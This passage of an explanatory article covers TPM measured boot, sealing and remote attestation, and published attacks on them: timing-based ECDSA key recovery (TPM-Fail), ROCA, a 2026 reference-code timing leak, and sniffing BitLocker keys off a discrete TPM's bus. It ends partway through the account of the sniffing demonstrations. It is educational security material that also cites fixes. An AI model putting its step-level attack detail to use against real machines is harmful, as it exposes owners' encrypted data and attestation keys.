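# Attacks on TPMs and firmware TPMs, and what they show about remote attestation

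## How measured boot and remote attestation with a TPM work

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component in a computer that creates and protects cryptographic keys, records the software the machine started with, and signs statements about that record. Most recent PCs have one, and Windows 11 requires it. Its most familiar use is disk encryption, in which the TPM releases the key to a laptop's disk only if the laptop has started its usual software. Remote attestation also uses this record. A distant party, called the verifier, requests signed evidence of what a machine booted before trusting it with data, keys or network access.

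The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry coalition, specifies how TPMs behave. Its specification, *TPM 2.0 Library*, is also published as an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889. The latest version, 185, adds key types meant to withstand quantum computers, as the group announced in *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026).

A TPM contains a random number generator, circuits or code for making and using keys, a little permanent memory, and a set of Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which hold the boot record. The permanent memory is too small to hold many keys, so the TPM encrypts most of them under its own storage key and passes the encrypted keys to the operating system, which stores them on disk and loads them back into the TPM when needed.

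TPMs come in two main forms. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, linked to the processor by a bus. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes these chips as common in business laptops and, by reputation, the most secure variant, because makers build them to resist physical tampering. A firmware TPM is a program running on a security processor inside the main chip. This is the Management Engine on Intel's desktop processors and the AMD Secure Processor on AMD's. A firmware TPM costs the PC maker almost nothing extra and has no exposed bus, but it is only as secure as the processor that hosts it. Software uses the same commands with either form, so the rest of this account applies to both.

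A TPM is a passive device. It carries out the commands it receives and does not scan the computer's memory or inspect the firmware. It even relies on other hardware to enforce the rule that certain commands may come only from certain privileged hardware. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) assigns that enforcement to the hardware that controls the channel, while the TPM acts on whatever reaches it. The PCRs therefore record what other components sent.

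### Measured boot

When a computer starts, a small piece of firmware runs first and loads more firmware, which loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system. In measured boot, as Osborn and Challener (2013) describe it, each piece of code measures the next one and adds the result to a PCR before running it. Measuring code means computing its hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length that changes completely if even one bit of the code changes.

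When the power comes on, the processor and the TPM reset together, and the PCRs that record the boot return to a known starting value, usually all zeros. The first code to run hashes the next stage, sends the hash to the TPM, adds an entry to the event log (a list in ordinary memory), and only then hands over control. Each stage does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement *m* to the old contents and hashes the two together:

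$$PCR_{new} = H(PCR_{old} \,\|\, m)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, today usually SHA-256, and the two bars mean that one string follows the other. This lets a single register combine any number of measurements into one 256-bit value.

As a simplified example, suppose *H* multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. A machine's firmware, boot loader and kernel (the core of the operating system) have measurements of 12, 45 and 30. Someone then alters only the boot loader, which changes its measurement from 45 to 46.

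| | Register after firmware | After boot loader | After kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved boot loader (45) | 12 | 29 | 33 |
| Altered boot loader (46) | 12 | 30 | 40 |

The final values differ even though the kernel is the same in both rows, because each value depends on everything before it. Order also matters. The measurements 12, 30 and 45, taken in that order, would give a final value of 43. Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues (2019) write in *BootKeeper* that the only way to reach a given value is to repeat the same measurements in the same order.

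By the time the altered boot loader runs, the firmware has already measured it and the register holds 30. But the boot loader controls the next measurement, so under the toy rule it could hide the change by sending 23 instead of the kernel's true 30. The register would then hold the approved value, since 7 × 30 + 23 = 233. A real hash function such as SHA-256 makes this impractical, because the attacker would have to find an input that hashes to one particular 256-bit value, and no known method can do that in any useful time.

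Measured boot can check every stage except the first, because no earlier code runs that could measure it independently. The starting value of the PCRs is public, and the measurements of the approved firmware are effectively public too. An attacker who rewrites the first code can therefore have it send the approved measurements, 12, 45 and 30, to the TPM and then run anything. The TCG's specification describes this first component as "implicitly trusted". It is a root of trust, which means that the other components rely on it to behave correctly and cannot check that it does. Older machines keep it in the same rewritable flash memory as the rest of the firmware and rely on signed updates to keep attackers out. Chevalier and colleagues cite Intel Boot Guard and HP Sure Start as newer designs that place it in protected hardware.

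Some processors can also start a second, shorter chain while the machine is running. The processor puts itself into a known state, then measures and runs one chosen piece of code, so this chain excludes the ordinary firmware. This is called a dynamic root of trust. The TCG treats the two chains as independent, except that both store their measurements in the same TPM.

A changed PCR value doesn't show whether the cause was a rootkit or a routine update. The event log provides that detail by listing every measurement and what was measured. Malicious software can edit the log, which sits in ordinary memory, but anyone can detect the tampering by running the listed measurements through the extend formula and comparing the result with the PCR value. The TCG states explicitly that the PCRs validate the log, not the reverse.

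Measured boot differs from secure boot, in which the firmware checks a digital signature on each stage against a list of permitted keys and refuses to run a stage that fails. Measured boot doesn't block any stage, so a machine with a malicious boot loader still starts normally. The only consequence is an unfamiliar value in a register, which matters only if someone checks it or if access to a secret depends on it. Secure boot alone gives a remote party no evidence that it was switched on. PCs commonly run both, and the firmware measures the secure boot settings into PCR 7 so that the record shows which rules were in force.

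### Sealing, and BitLocker's chain of keys

Sealing uses the record locally. Software gives the TPM a secret and a condition, such as a set of PCR values. The TPM encrypts the secret under its storage key and returns the encrypted object. When software later tries to unseal the secret, the TPM compares the current PCRs with the stored condition, without using the event log, and releases the secret only if they match.

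This all-or-nothing behaviour explains why a TPM has many PCRs. The TCG notes that attestation alone would need only a few, since the log records the details. Sealing works better when each PCR covers one kind of thing, so that a user can, for example, tie a secret to the firmware code without tying it to every setting in the firmware menu. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists the usual assignment, in which PCRs 0 to 7 cover the firmware, its settings and the boot loader, and PCRs 8 to 15 are for the operating system.

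BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, is the best-known user of sealing and the target of several of the attacks in later sections. It has a chain of keys:

- The Full Volume Encryption Key encrypts the data on the disk.
- The Volume Master Key (VMK) encrypts the Full Volume Encryption Key.
- One or more "protectors" each encrypt a copy of the VMK. By default there are two, the TPM and a long numeric recovery key that the user is supposed to keep somewhere safe.

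All the encrypted copies are stored in an unencrypted part of the disk. They can't be decrypted without a protector, but any one protector is enough. Nurmi (2020), writing for the security firm WithSecure, explains that the extra level of keys helps if a protector leaks. Windows can then make a new VMK and re-encrypt one short key with it, instead of re-encrypting the whole disk.

When the TPM is BitLocker's only protector, the user notices nothing during a normal boot. The PCRs match, the TPM releases the VMK, and Windows decrypts the disk and shows its login screen. From then on, the login prompt keeps a thief out. If the PCRs do not match, the TPM does not release the VMK, and BitLocker prompts for the recovery key. Someone who moves the disk to another computer gets only ciphertext, because the VMK is sealed to the original computer's TPM.

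Published accounts list different PCRs for BitLocker, and each is right for some machines. Jacob and colleagues list 0, 2, 4 and 11, while *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) gives 7 and 11 as Windows' default. According to Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs*, BitLocker uses PCR 7 if secure boot is on and the measurements in that register have exactly the expected form. Otherwise it uses the longer list, for example when an expansion card loads its own driver during boot.

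| PCR | What it records | Used with 7 and 11 | Used with 0, 2, 4 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Core firmware code | no | yes |
| 2 | Code from expansion cards | no | yes |
| 4 | Boot loader code | no | yes |
| 7 | Secure boot settings, and the certificate that validated the boot loader | yes | no |
| 11 | Nothing until Windows has unsealed the VMK | yes | yes |

The firmware leaves PCR 11 at zero, and Windows extends it right after obtaining the VMK. The TPM unseals the VMK only when PCR 11 is zero, so no program that runs later in the same session can unseal it again.

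Microsoft sees no security downside to the longer list, but the two choices prove different things. PCRs 0, 2 and 4 hold hashes of the code itself, so a firmware update changes them. PCR 7 holds the secure boot policy and the signer, so a seal to it survives an ordinary firmware update. Microsoft tells owners of machines sealed to PCR 7 to suspend BitLocker only when an update changes that policy. However, a seal to PCR 7 gives a much weaker guarantee, because it shows that Microsoft signed the boot loader but not which boot loader ran. Two boot loaders signed under the same certificate produce the same PCR 7 value, even if one is an old version with a known vulnerability, unless the machine's list of revoked software names it.

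BitLocker users can require a PIN, a key on a USB stick, or both, in addition to matching PCRs. With a PIN, the TPM unseals the BitLocker key only if both the PCR values and the PIN are correct, so a thief who has learned the PIN still cannot get the key by booting other software.

A PIN can be short because the TPM limits guessing. Jacob and colleagues report that after 32 failed attempts, Windows allows one further try every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. The TPM enforces this limit with an internal counter, so the limit no longer applies if an attacker can extract the TPM's secrets and test PINs on another computer. A six-digit PIN then offers almost no protection, because a computer can easily try a million candidates. A long passphrase does not have this weakness, since its strength comes from the number of possibilities, not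 from a limit on guessing.

### Remote attestation

With sealing, the TPM checks the machine's state locally, whereas remote attestation leaves that judgement to an outside verifier, such as a company's server deciding whether to admit a laptop or a customer deciding whether to send data to a rented computer. The verifier cannot see the machine and has to assume that its operating system may be hostile, so the evidence it receives must be reliable even if malicious software relayed it.

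Remote attestation relies on two keys in the TPM. The endorsement key identifies the TPM as genuine. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the public half, and the private half stays in the TPM. On most TPMs this key can only decrypt, so a second key, the attestation key, signs. The TPM creates the attestation key internally and restricts it to signing statements that the TPM generated. Without that restriction, software could write a false statement in the right format and have the TPM sign it.

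A verifier that receives a signature still needs evidence that the attestation key is in a real TPM. A preliminary exchange, normally done once, provides it. A certificate authority encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key and ties it to the name of the attestation key. The TPM decrypts the secret with its endorsement key, but releases it only if it also holds the attestation key of that name. When the machine returns the right secret, the authority concludes that both keys are in the same genuine TPM and issues a certificate for the attestation key.

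Attestation begins when the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. Software on the machine passes the nonce to the TPM along with a list of the PCRs the verifier wants. The TPM then uses the attestation key to sign a structure containing the nonce and a hash of those PCRs' values. The signed structure is called a quote. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a quote while the machine was clean and present it again after infecting the machine.

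The machine returns the quote, the event log and the certificate for the attestation key. The verifier follows the certificates up to an authority it already trusts, checks the signature on the quote, and confirms that the fresh number inside is the one it sent. It can now trust the PCR values, but they are only hashes. It then applies the extend formula to the entries in the event log, beginning from the starting value, and compares the result with the quote. If they differ, someone has altered the log or left something out, and the verifier rejects the evidence.

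To judge the log's contents, the verifier needs reference values, the measurements that approved firmware should produce. The TCG expects the firmware's maker to supply them in a signed file called a Reference Integrity Manifest. *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021), from TianoCore, the open-source project behind much PC firmware, explains that the platform presents its log and PCRs as evidence, which the verifier compares with the manifest's assertions. The verifier can check some registers against a single expected value. For example, Intel's attestation documentation notes that PCR 0 depends only on the firmware version and is identical on every host with the same firmware. Registers that record settings or attached devices vary between machines, so the verifier has to check the log entry by entry.

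### Five conditions for believing a quote

The cryptography in this exchange proves only that a key with a valid certificate signed these PCR values together with this fresh number. The verifier can conclude that the machine is running approved firmware only if five further conditions hold. The verifier cannot confirm any of them from the quote alone, and researchers have broken several in practice.

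1. **The first code to run measures the next stage correctly.** Every later entry depends on it, and the TPM accepts whatever measurements arrive. If an attacker can replace this code, or if the manufacturer wrote it badly and it skips part of the firmware, the quote carries a valid signature over a false history.

2. **The PCRs reset only when the whole machine resets.** If someone can return the registers to zero while other software keeps running, that software can feed in the approved measurements one after another and arrive at the approved value. The TCG forbids a TPM reset without a reset of the host. But that is a rule for whoever designs the motherboard. A discrete TPM learns of a reset from an electrical signal and has no means of checking that the processor received the same one.

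3. **The attestation key exists only inside the TPM.** Anyone with a copy can sign any PCR values with any fresh number, and no verifier could tell the difference. An attacker can also aim at the preliminary exchange and obtain a certificate for a key that was never in a TPM. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) described a flaw of this kind in the group's own reference code: an attacker could get a TPM to certify an outside key as one of its own. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, adds that the attacker needs privileged access on the machine. That is a real hurdle for a thief with a locked laptop and none at all for an owner who wants to deceive a verifier.

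4. **The quote comes from the machine in question.** A quote identifies a TPM, and the verifier cares about a computer. An infected machine could forward the fresh number to a clean one and return the clean machine's quote, which would pass every check. The TCG requires a one-to-one tie between TPM and motherboard but leaves the method to the manufacturer; its example is a soldered chip. Solder keeps the TPM on its board. It does not show a distant party which board is answering, so the verifier needs some separate record of which endorsement key belongs to which machine, and some reason to think that the machine it is dealing with is the one that signed.

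5. **A matching measurement means sound firmware that is still running.** A hash identifies code and does not evaluate it. Approved firmware can contain a hole that its maker has not found, or has found and fixed in a later version that this machine lacks. There is also a gap in time. Each stage measures the next one just before running it, and nothing in measured boot repeats the measurement afterwards. If an attacker takes over the firmware or the operating system an hour later through a bug, without loading anything that the machine measures, the PCRs keep their approved values until the next restart.

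## TPM-Fail and the recovery of signing keys from timing

A verifier that accepts a quote assumes that the attestation key exists only inside the TPM. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that software could recover the private signing keys of some TPMs without anyone opening the computer. The researchers measured how long a TPM took to produce each signature, then calculated the key from about 1,300 signatures and their timings. They presented the work at USENIX Security in August 2020.

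TPM-Fail is a side-channel attack, which means it infers a secret from a physical by-product of a computation, in this case how long the computation takes. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing alone can reveal keys. The defence, which is nearly as old, is to write cryptographic code whose running time does not depend on any secret. The flaw that TPM-Fail exploits is therefore in two manufacturers' code, and the signature schemes themselves remain sound.

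### The one-time number in an ECDSA signature

The keys at risk belong to elliptic-curve signature schemes, the most common of which is ECDSA (Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm). ECDSA works with points on a curve, where adding two points gives a third. Adding *k* copies of a fixed public point *G* gives a point written *kG*. A computer can do this quickly, but finding *k* from *kG* is infeasible when *k* is a 256-bit number. The points repeat after *n* additions, where *n* is a public number close to 2²⁵⁶, so the arithmetic below is modulo *n*, which means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts.

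The signer has a private key *d* and publishes the point *dG*. To sign a message whose hash is *z*, the signer picks a new random number *k*, takes *r* from the horizontal coordinate of *kG*, and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(z + dr) \bmod n$$

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Both *k* and the verifier's fresh number in a quote are called nonces, but *k* must stay secret, while the verifier's number is public.

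The formula shows why. Anyone who holds the signature and the message knows *s*, *r* and *z*, which leaves two unknowns, *k* and *d*. If *k* leaks, one line of algebra gives the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n$$

Using the same *k* for two different messages is just as damaging. Both signatures then contain the same *r*, and subtracting one equation from the other removes *d* and leaves *k* as the only unknown. A TPM must therefore choose a new *k* for each signature and reveal nothing about it. Moghimi and colleagues needed to know only that certain values of *k* started with a few zeros.

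### What the signing time revealed

The slow step in signing is computing *kG*. A simple method reads the bits of *k* starting with the most significant, doubles a running total at each bit, and adds *G* whenever the bit is 1. If *k* begins with zeros, the program can skip them and start at the first 1. Signing then takes slightly less time, so an attacker who measures that time can estimate how many leading zero bits *k* had.

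The two vulnerable TPMs leaked timing information in different patterns. A discrete TPM from STMicroelectronics, the ST33TPHF2ESPI, apparently skipped leading zeros one bit at a time. Each extra leading zero shortened signing by about 200,000 cycles of the PC's processor, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the total. Intel's firmware TPM handled *k* in groups of four bits and skipped a leading group only if all four bits were zero. Its signing times therefore fell into clusters, the slowest for a *k* with a non-zero first group, the next slowest for a *k* with one leading group of zeros, and so on. Moghimi reports in *Remote Timing Attacks on TPMs, AKA TPM-Fail* that neighbouring clusters were 1.1 milliseconds apart, in an operation that takes about 130 milliseconds.

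Neither company publishes this code, so the researchers inferred its design from the measurements. They first signed with keys they knew, which let them calculate *k* for each signature and plot its length against the signing time. Later they repeated the attack on keys that the TPMs had generated internally and never disclosed, and checked each recovered key against its public key.

A TPM is slow, which helps the attacker. Moghimi gives clock speeds of roughly 32 to 120 MHz, compared with more than 2 GHz for a PC's processor, so the processor's cycle counter can time the TPM's operations very precisely.

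Moghimi and colleagues tested eight machines. Five used Intel's firmware TPM, and the other three had discrete chips from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton. The Infineon chip's ECDSA signing times varied, but the researchers found no link between the variation and *k*. The Nuvoton chip's ECDSA signing time was constant. The researchers also timed signatures with RSA, an older scheme that does not use elliptic curves. On the Intel and Nuvoton TPMs, those times depended on the key, but they leaked only a few bits, which did not seem enough to recover an RSA key.

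### From short one-time numbers to the private key

Rearranging the signing formula for the *i*-th signature gives

$$k_i - s_i^{-1} r_i d - s_i^{-1} z_i \equiv 0 \pmod n$$

The attacker can compute everything here except *k<sub>i</sub>* and *d*. Writing *A<sub>i</sub>* = −*s<sub>i</sub>*⁻¹*r<sub>i</sub>* and *B<sub>i</sub>* = −*s<sub>i</sub>*⁻¹*z<sub>i</sub>* for the known parts turns it into

$$k_i + A_i d + B_i \equiv 0 \pmod n$$

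Collecting more signatures doesn't make these equations solvable by ordinary algebra, because each signature adds a new unknown *k<sub>i</sub>*, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations. Timing supplies the missing information, because the fast signatures are the ones with a small *k<sub>i</sub>*. If the attacker keeps only those, few values of *d* can make every *k<sub>i</sub>* small at once. Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan described this kind of problem in 1996 as the hidden number problem.

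A toy version shows how quickly the candidates run out. Let *n* be 101, so that *d* is between 1 and 100, and suppose that timing has shown two signatures to have values of *k* no larger than 6. With the known numbers filled in and moved to the right, the equations are

$$k_1 \equiv 23d + 63, \qquad k_2 \equiv 58d + 78 \pmod{101}$$

Only six values of *d* make *k*₁ small enough:

| Candidate *d* | *k*₁ | *k*₂ |
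|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 72 | 2 | 12 |
| 94 | 3 | 76 |
| 15 | 4 | 39 |
| 37 | 5 | 2 |
| 59 | 6 | 66 |

The second signature rules out all but 37, which is the private key.

With a real key, nobody can draw up such a table. One signature with four leading zeros still leaves about 2²⁵² candidates. The attacker instead turns the equations into a problem about a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Every point of the grid is a sum of whole-number multiples of a few fixed arrows from the origin. The attacker builds the arrows from *n*, the *A<sub>i</sub>* and the *B<sub>i</sub>*, with one dimension for each signature and two more. If there are *t* signatures and *K* is the upper limit on the *k<sub>i</sub>*, one point of the resulting grid is, apart from some minus signs,

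$$(k_1, k_2, \ldots, k_t, \; Kd/n, \; K)$$

Computing this point directly would require knowing *d*, but every coordinate is at most *K*, so the point lies unusually close to the origin. Standard programs for finding short vectors in a lattice can locate it, and its second-to-last coordinate gives *d*. With too few signatures, other lattice points lie equally close and the search returns the wrong one. Each added signature makes the right point easier to distinguish. In these attacks the search took between two seconds and about a minute, so the attacker spends almost all of the time collecting signatures.

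The attack needs at least 256 / 4 = 64 signatures for which *k* starts with four zero bits, because each gives four bits of information about the 256-bit key. Moghimi and colleagues used 78 and recovered the key in 92 per cent of attempts. Since *k* is random, one signature in 16 has four leading zeros, so 78 usable signatures require 78 × 16 = 1,248 signing operations. The paper rounds this to 1,300, which would yield about 81 usable signatures.

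| Leading zero bits | How often they occur | Theoretical minimum | Usable signatures needed | Signing operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 64 | 78 | 1,248 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 32 | 34 | 8,704 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 22 | 23 | 94,208 |

Shorter values of *k* reduce the number of usable signatures the attack needs, but they are so rare that the total number it must collect rises steeply. With clean measurements, using values of *k* at least four bits shorter than full length requires the fewest signatures overall.

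### Administrator, ordinary user and network client

The researchers ran the attack from three positions. An administrator could modify the operating system's TPM driver to check continuously whether the TPM had finished. The normal Linux driver waits 20 milliseconds before its first check and then keeps doubling the wait, which makes the timing less precise. An ordinary user had to time the whole request from outside the driver. A network client could not run anything on the machine and could time only the machine's replies.

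| Attacker | TPM | Scheme | Signatures | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | STMicroelectronics | ECDSA | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Administrator | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Administrator | Intel firmware TPM | Schnorr | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Client of a VPN server | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 44,032 | about 5 hours |

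Some of the reported times are too short. The paper's abstract gives a time of under two minutes for recovering a key from the Intel TPM, but its results give four. Four is more credible, because 1,248 signatures at 130 milliseconds each take at least 2.7 minutes. By the same arithmetic, the ordinary user would need over half an hour, not the reported 18 minutes. The extra time would hardly matter to an attacker.

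The attack needed far more signatures from the STMicroelectronics chip because its timing leak was finer. The signing times did not form clusters that separated short values of *k* from the rest, so the researchers collected 40,000 signatures and kept only the 35 fastest, assuming that the *k* in each had eight leading zero bits.

TPM-Fail demonstrates its network attack on strongSwan, an open-source virtual private network (VPN) program, running on a server that kept its authentication key in Intel's firmware TPM. When a client connects, the server has the TPM sign a message containing a random number from the client. The malicious client timed the reply, stored the signature, dropped the connection and started again, collecting about 139 signatures a minute. An attacker who recovered the key from these timings and signatures could impersonate the VPN server.

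Network noise changed the best strategy. The client could no longer reliably identify signatures with four leading zeros, and an attack using them would have needed about 71,000 handshakes. Signatures with eight leading zeros stood out better, though the filter still discarded about four-fifths of them. That loss raises the ideal 8,704 handshakes to 44,032, which the abstract rounds to 45,000. Moghimi and colleagues estimated this number by collecting about 198,000 handshakes and calculating how many of them an attacker would have needed. They similarly estimated the figure for the ordinary user from 219,000 signatures.

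In the remote attack experiments, the client and server shared one network switch. Moghimi measured an average round trip of 0.7 milliseconds between them, less than the 1.1-millisecond gap between timing clusters. A round trip from the same network to a public internet server averaged 19 milliseconds. The researchers expected the attack to work between machines in one data centre or organisation, where connections are fast and stable, but they did not demonstrate it across the open internet.

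### What a leaked key does to a quote

Moghimi and colleagues recovered signing keys but did not forge a quote and present it to a verifier. Forging one would take little more work, because anyone who steals an attestation key can sign false quotes that pass every check. The third condition for believing a quote, that the attestation key exists only inside the TPM, therefore fails without anyone opening the computer's case.

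The experiments came close to this case in two ways. The researchers had the TPM generate the VPN server's key as an attestation key, though they signed its certificate themselves. They also used the TPM's quote command to time Intel's version of the Schnorr scheme, another elliptic-curve signature, so the operation that leaked was the signing of PCR values.

Remote attestation also gives the attacker the strongest of the three positions. A hostile operating system or owner can modify the driver and repeatedly request quotes with fresh nonces it chooses, without contacting the verifier. On a vulnerable Intel machine, a few minutes of requests would be enough to recover the signing key. The voltage attack by Jacob and colleagues, by comparison, requires physical access to the opened machine.

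TPM-Fail requires a vulnerable TPM and an elliptic-curve attestation key, since the RSA leaks were too small to use. It also does not expose sealed secrets such as BitLocker's Volume Master Key, because the TPM storage key that encrypts them does not sign anything. The attack therefore does not help a thief with a locked laptop.

The evidence is less complete for ECDAA, an anonymous attestation scheme that lets a verifier confirm that a genuine TPM signed a statement without learning which one. ECDAA needs a special type of curve. Moghimi and colleagues ran ordinary ECDSA, not ECDAA, on this curve in the Intel TPM and found the same leak, which was clearer because signing took almost twice as long. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) timed ECDAA signatures directly and found that the time depended on *k* in certain TPMs from Intel, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton. The lattice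 method should therefore apply to ECDAA, but neither group reports extracting an ECDAA key.

### Certificates and repairs

The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at level 2 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, and at level EAL4+ under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which approved laboratories test a product against a published list of requirements. The list for TPMs explicitly includes resistance to timing attacks. The laboratory nevertheless passed the chip, although software running on an ordinary PC could recover its key in 80 minutes. Intel's firmware TPM was also vulnerable to timing attacks, but according to Svenda and colleagues it had no certificate under either scheme.

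Part of Intel's mistake was failing to update its own cryptography library in the firmware TPM. Moghimi and colleagues reported the flaw on 1 February 2019, and within two weeks Intel replied that the library version was outdated. According to Moghimi's timeline, researchers had reported leaks in that library in June 2018. Intel assigned the identifier CVE-2019-11090 to the firmware TPM's flaws and released new firmware for the Management Engine on 12 November 2019.

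STMicroelectronics received a report of the flaw in its chip in May 2019, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2019-16863. The company sent the researchers a corrected chip, and in September they confirmed that it resisted the attack. Moghimi says HP and Lenovo then issued firmware updates for their computers.

An operating system could also hide the leak by delaying TPM replies so that they all take the same time. Moghimi and colleagues suggest this as a stopgap against ordinary users and network clients. It cannot help a remote verifier, because an administrator who wants the key can remove the delay.

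Updating the firmware stops the leak but does not protect a key that has already been stolen. The owner has to create a new attestation key, and the verifier has to stop accepting the old one. The verifier also needs to know whether the update was installed. The Trusted Computing Group points out that software on the machine often installs a TPM update and reports the result, and its report may be false. Updates are also slow to reach machines because both the TPM's maker and the computer's maker have to take part. As a remedy, version 184 of the TPM specification, from 2025, provides keys that depend on the TPM's own firmware. On a TPM that supports them, installing a patch produces a new endorsement key with a new certificate, which the old firmware cannot use.

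### ROCA, and leaks that need no stopwatch

TPM-Fail was the second attack in two years to recover private keys held in certified TPMs. In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues published ROCA, a flaw in the way Infineon's chips generated RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and its security depends on nobody being able to find them. Infineon's method, in use since 2004, produced primes with a special structure that made the search practical. The attacker needed only the public key, which is meant to be shared, and did not have to collect signatures or measure timings.

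ROCA affected RSA keys that the chip generated itself, including attestation keys. It may not have affected endorsement keys. Svenda and colleagues had only two endorsement keys from vulnerable Infineon TPMs to examine, and found no trace of the flaw in either, apparently because the factory had generated them on other equipment and then loaded them into the chips.

Their study covers 78 firmware versions from six manufacturers, with elliptic-curve data for 45 of them, and shows that the 2019 tests of a few chips missed a good deal. Nuvoton's firmware version 1.3.2.8, which took constant time in those earlier tests, is constant-time only for ECDSA. Its Schnorr signatures, ECDAA signatures and key generation all leak. Moghimi and colleagues had not looked for leaks in those operations on that chip.

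The worst finding was that three older versions of Intel's firmware TPM always set the last 32 bits of *k* to the same value. An attacker who knows those bits can remove them from the equations, leaving an unknown of only 224 bits. This is the hidden number problem again, with 32 bits of information per signature instead of four. In theory eight signatures (256 / 32) are enough to recover the key, though Svenda and colleagues needed nine.

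The attack requires no timing measurements, so signatures made years ago are as useful as new ones. Anyone with a log of nine old quotes from an affected machine can compute its attestation key. Later firmware fixes the fault for new signatures, but a key that signed under the old firmware remains exposed for as long as a verifier accepts it.

### The 2026 leak in the reference code

A newer timing attack targets the certification of attestation keys. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a leak in all revisions up to 184 of the sample TPM code that the group publishes to help manufacturers. The time the TPM takes to decrypt a message with an RSA key depends on the decrypted content.

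The leak undermines the preliminary exchange in which a certificate authority tests an attestation key with a secret encrypted to the endorsement key. The attacker sends the TPM chosen messages, times each decryption, and gradually works out the authority's secret. The authority then certifies a key that was never in a TPM. The endorsement key does not leak, and the attacker does not need it.

The attack requires privileged access to the TPM, as the administrator's version of TPM-Fail does. The CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) lists AMD and Intel as affected. The notice, last revised on 12 August, lists the status of most other companies, including Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics, as unknown.

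A certificate authority can defend itself without waiting for updates by using elliptic-curve endorsement keys, which do not have this flaw and which most recent PC TPMs support. For RSA keys, it can set a time limit for the response. The Trusted Computing Group estimates that an attacker has to time about one decryption for each bit recovered. If each decryption takes 100 milliseconds, an attacker with 100 seconds can time 1,000 of them, less than half the number needed for a 2,048-bit message. The limit works because the authority chooses a new secret each time, so the attacker cannot start early. It would not stop TPM-Fail, which targets a long-lived key, because the attacker can collect signatures for weeks before the verifier asks for a quote.

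## Reading BitLocker keys off the bus of a discrete TPM

Bus sniffing requires no flaw in the TPM chip. Unlike TPM-Fail, which recovered keys meant to stay inside the TPM, it captures a secret that the TPM is meant to release. When a Windows laptop with a discrete TPM starts normally, the TPM unseals BitLocker's Volume Master Key (VMK) and sends it to the processor over wires on the motherboard. Windows does not request encryption on that link, so anyone who records the signals gets the key to the disk.

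### Why the key travels unencrypted

A TPM is far too slow to decrypt a whole disk, so it unseals the VMK and sends it to the processor, which decrypts the data. With a firmware TPM, the key stays inside the main chip during this transfer, but a discrete TPM has to send it over a bus, a set of wires that carries data between chips. The TPM standard allows three kinds of bus: LPC (Low Pin Count), which is common in older PCs; SPI (Serial Peripheral Interface), which has largely replaced LPC; and I2C, a simple two-wire bus.

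All three are slow by modern standards, which is fine for a TPM because it exchanges so little data, but also makes eavesdropping easier. Nurmi notes that the standard requires an SPI TPM to support clock speeds of 10 to 24 MHz, and that a recorder should sample at least four times faster than the clock. Inexpensive instruments can record at the resulting rate of about 100 million samples a second.

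The TPM often shares its bus with other chips, so an attacker may be able to read the traffic without touching the TPM. The TPM's tamper-resistant packaging protects secrets inside the chip, but not the VMK once it has been sent over the bus.

Measured boot does not help either. According to Compass Security, a Swiss testing firm, when Windows 11 turns BitLocker on by default, the TPM is the only protector used at start-up unless someone configures it otherwise. Turning on a stolen computer does not change its software, so the PCRs match and the key crosses the bus before the login screen appears.

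### From a recording to a readable disk

The attacker opens the case, attaches a recording device to the bus and switches the laptop on. The device records all the traffic between the TPM and the processor during start-up. The 32-byte VMK is easy to find in the recording because BitLocker puts it in a small data structure whose layout is public.

Once the attacker has the VMK, they no longer need the TPM. They can decrypt the disk on another computer with free software and without the Windows password.

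The VMK is the same at every boot. Dewaele and Oberson, in *TPM sniffing*, describe a loose connection that garbled a few characters of the key in each recording. They worked out the correct key by comparing recordings from four boots. Because the key stays the same, a single good recording opens the disk, or any copy of it, until someone makes Windows replace the VMK.

The attacker can also write to the disk. Dewaele and Oberson say an attacker could read the local password database and the stored login data of the last ten company users, or install malware and return the laptop. The security firm NVISO adds that certificates or passwords stored on the disk may give access to the employer's network. Nurmi notes that employees could use the attack on their own work laptops to give themselves administrator rights.

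### The demonstrations

Engineers knew about this weakness long before cheap tools existed to exploit it. Douglas MacIver of Microsoft gave a talk on attacking BitLocker at a 2006 security conference, and Microsoft still cited his slides when researchers reported sniffing attacks in 2019. Johannes Winter and Kurt Dietrich studied the TPM's connection directly in *A Hijacker's Guide to the LPC Bus* (2011), which also covers attacks that alter the traffic.

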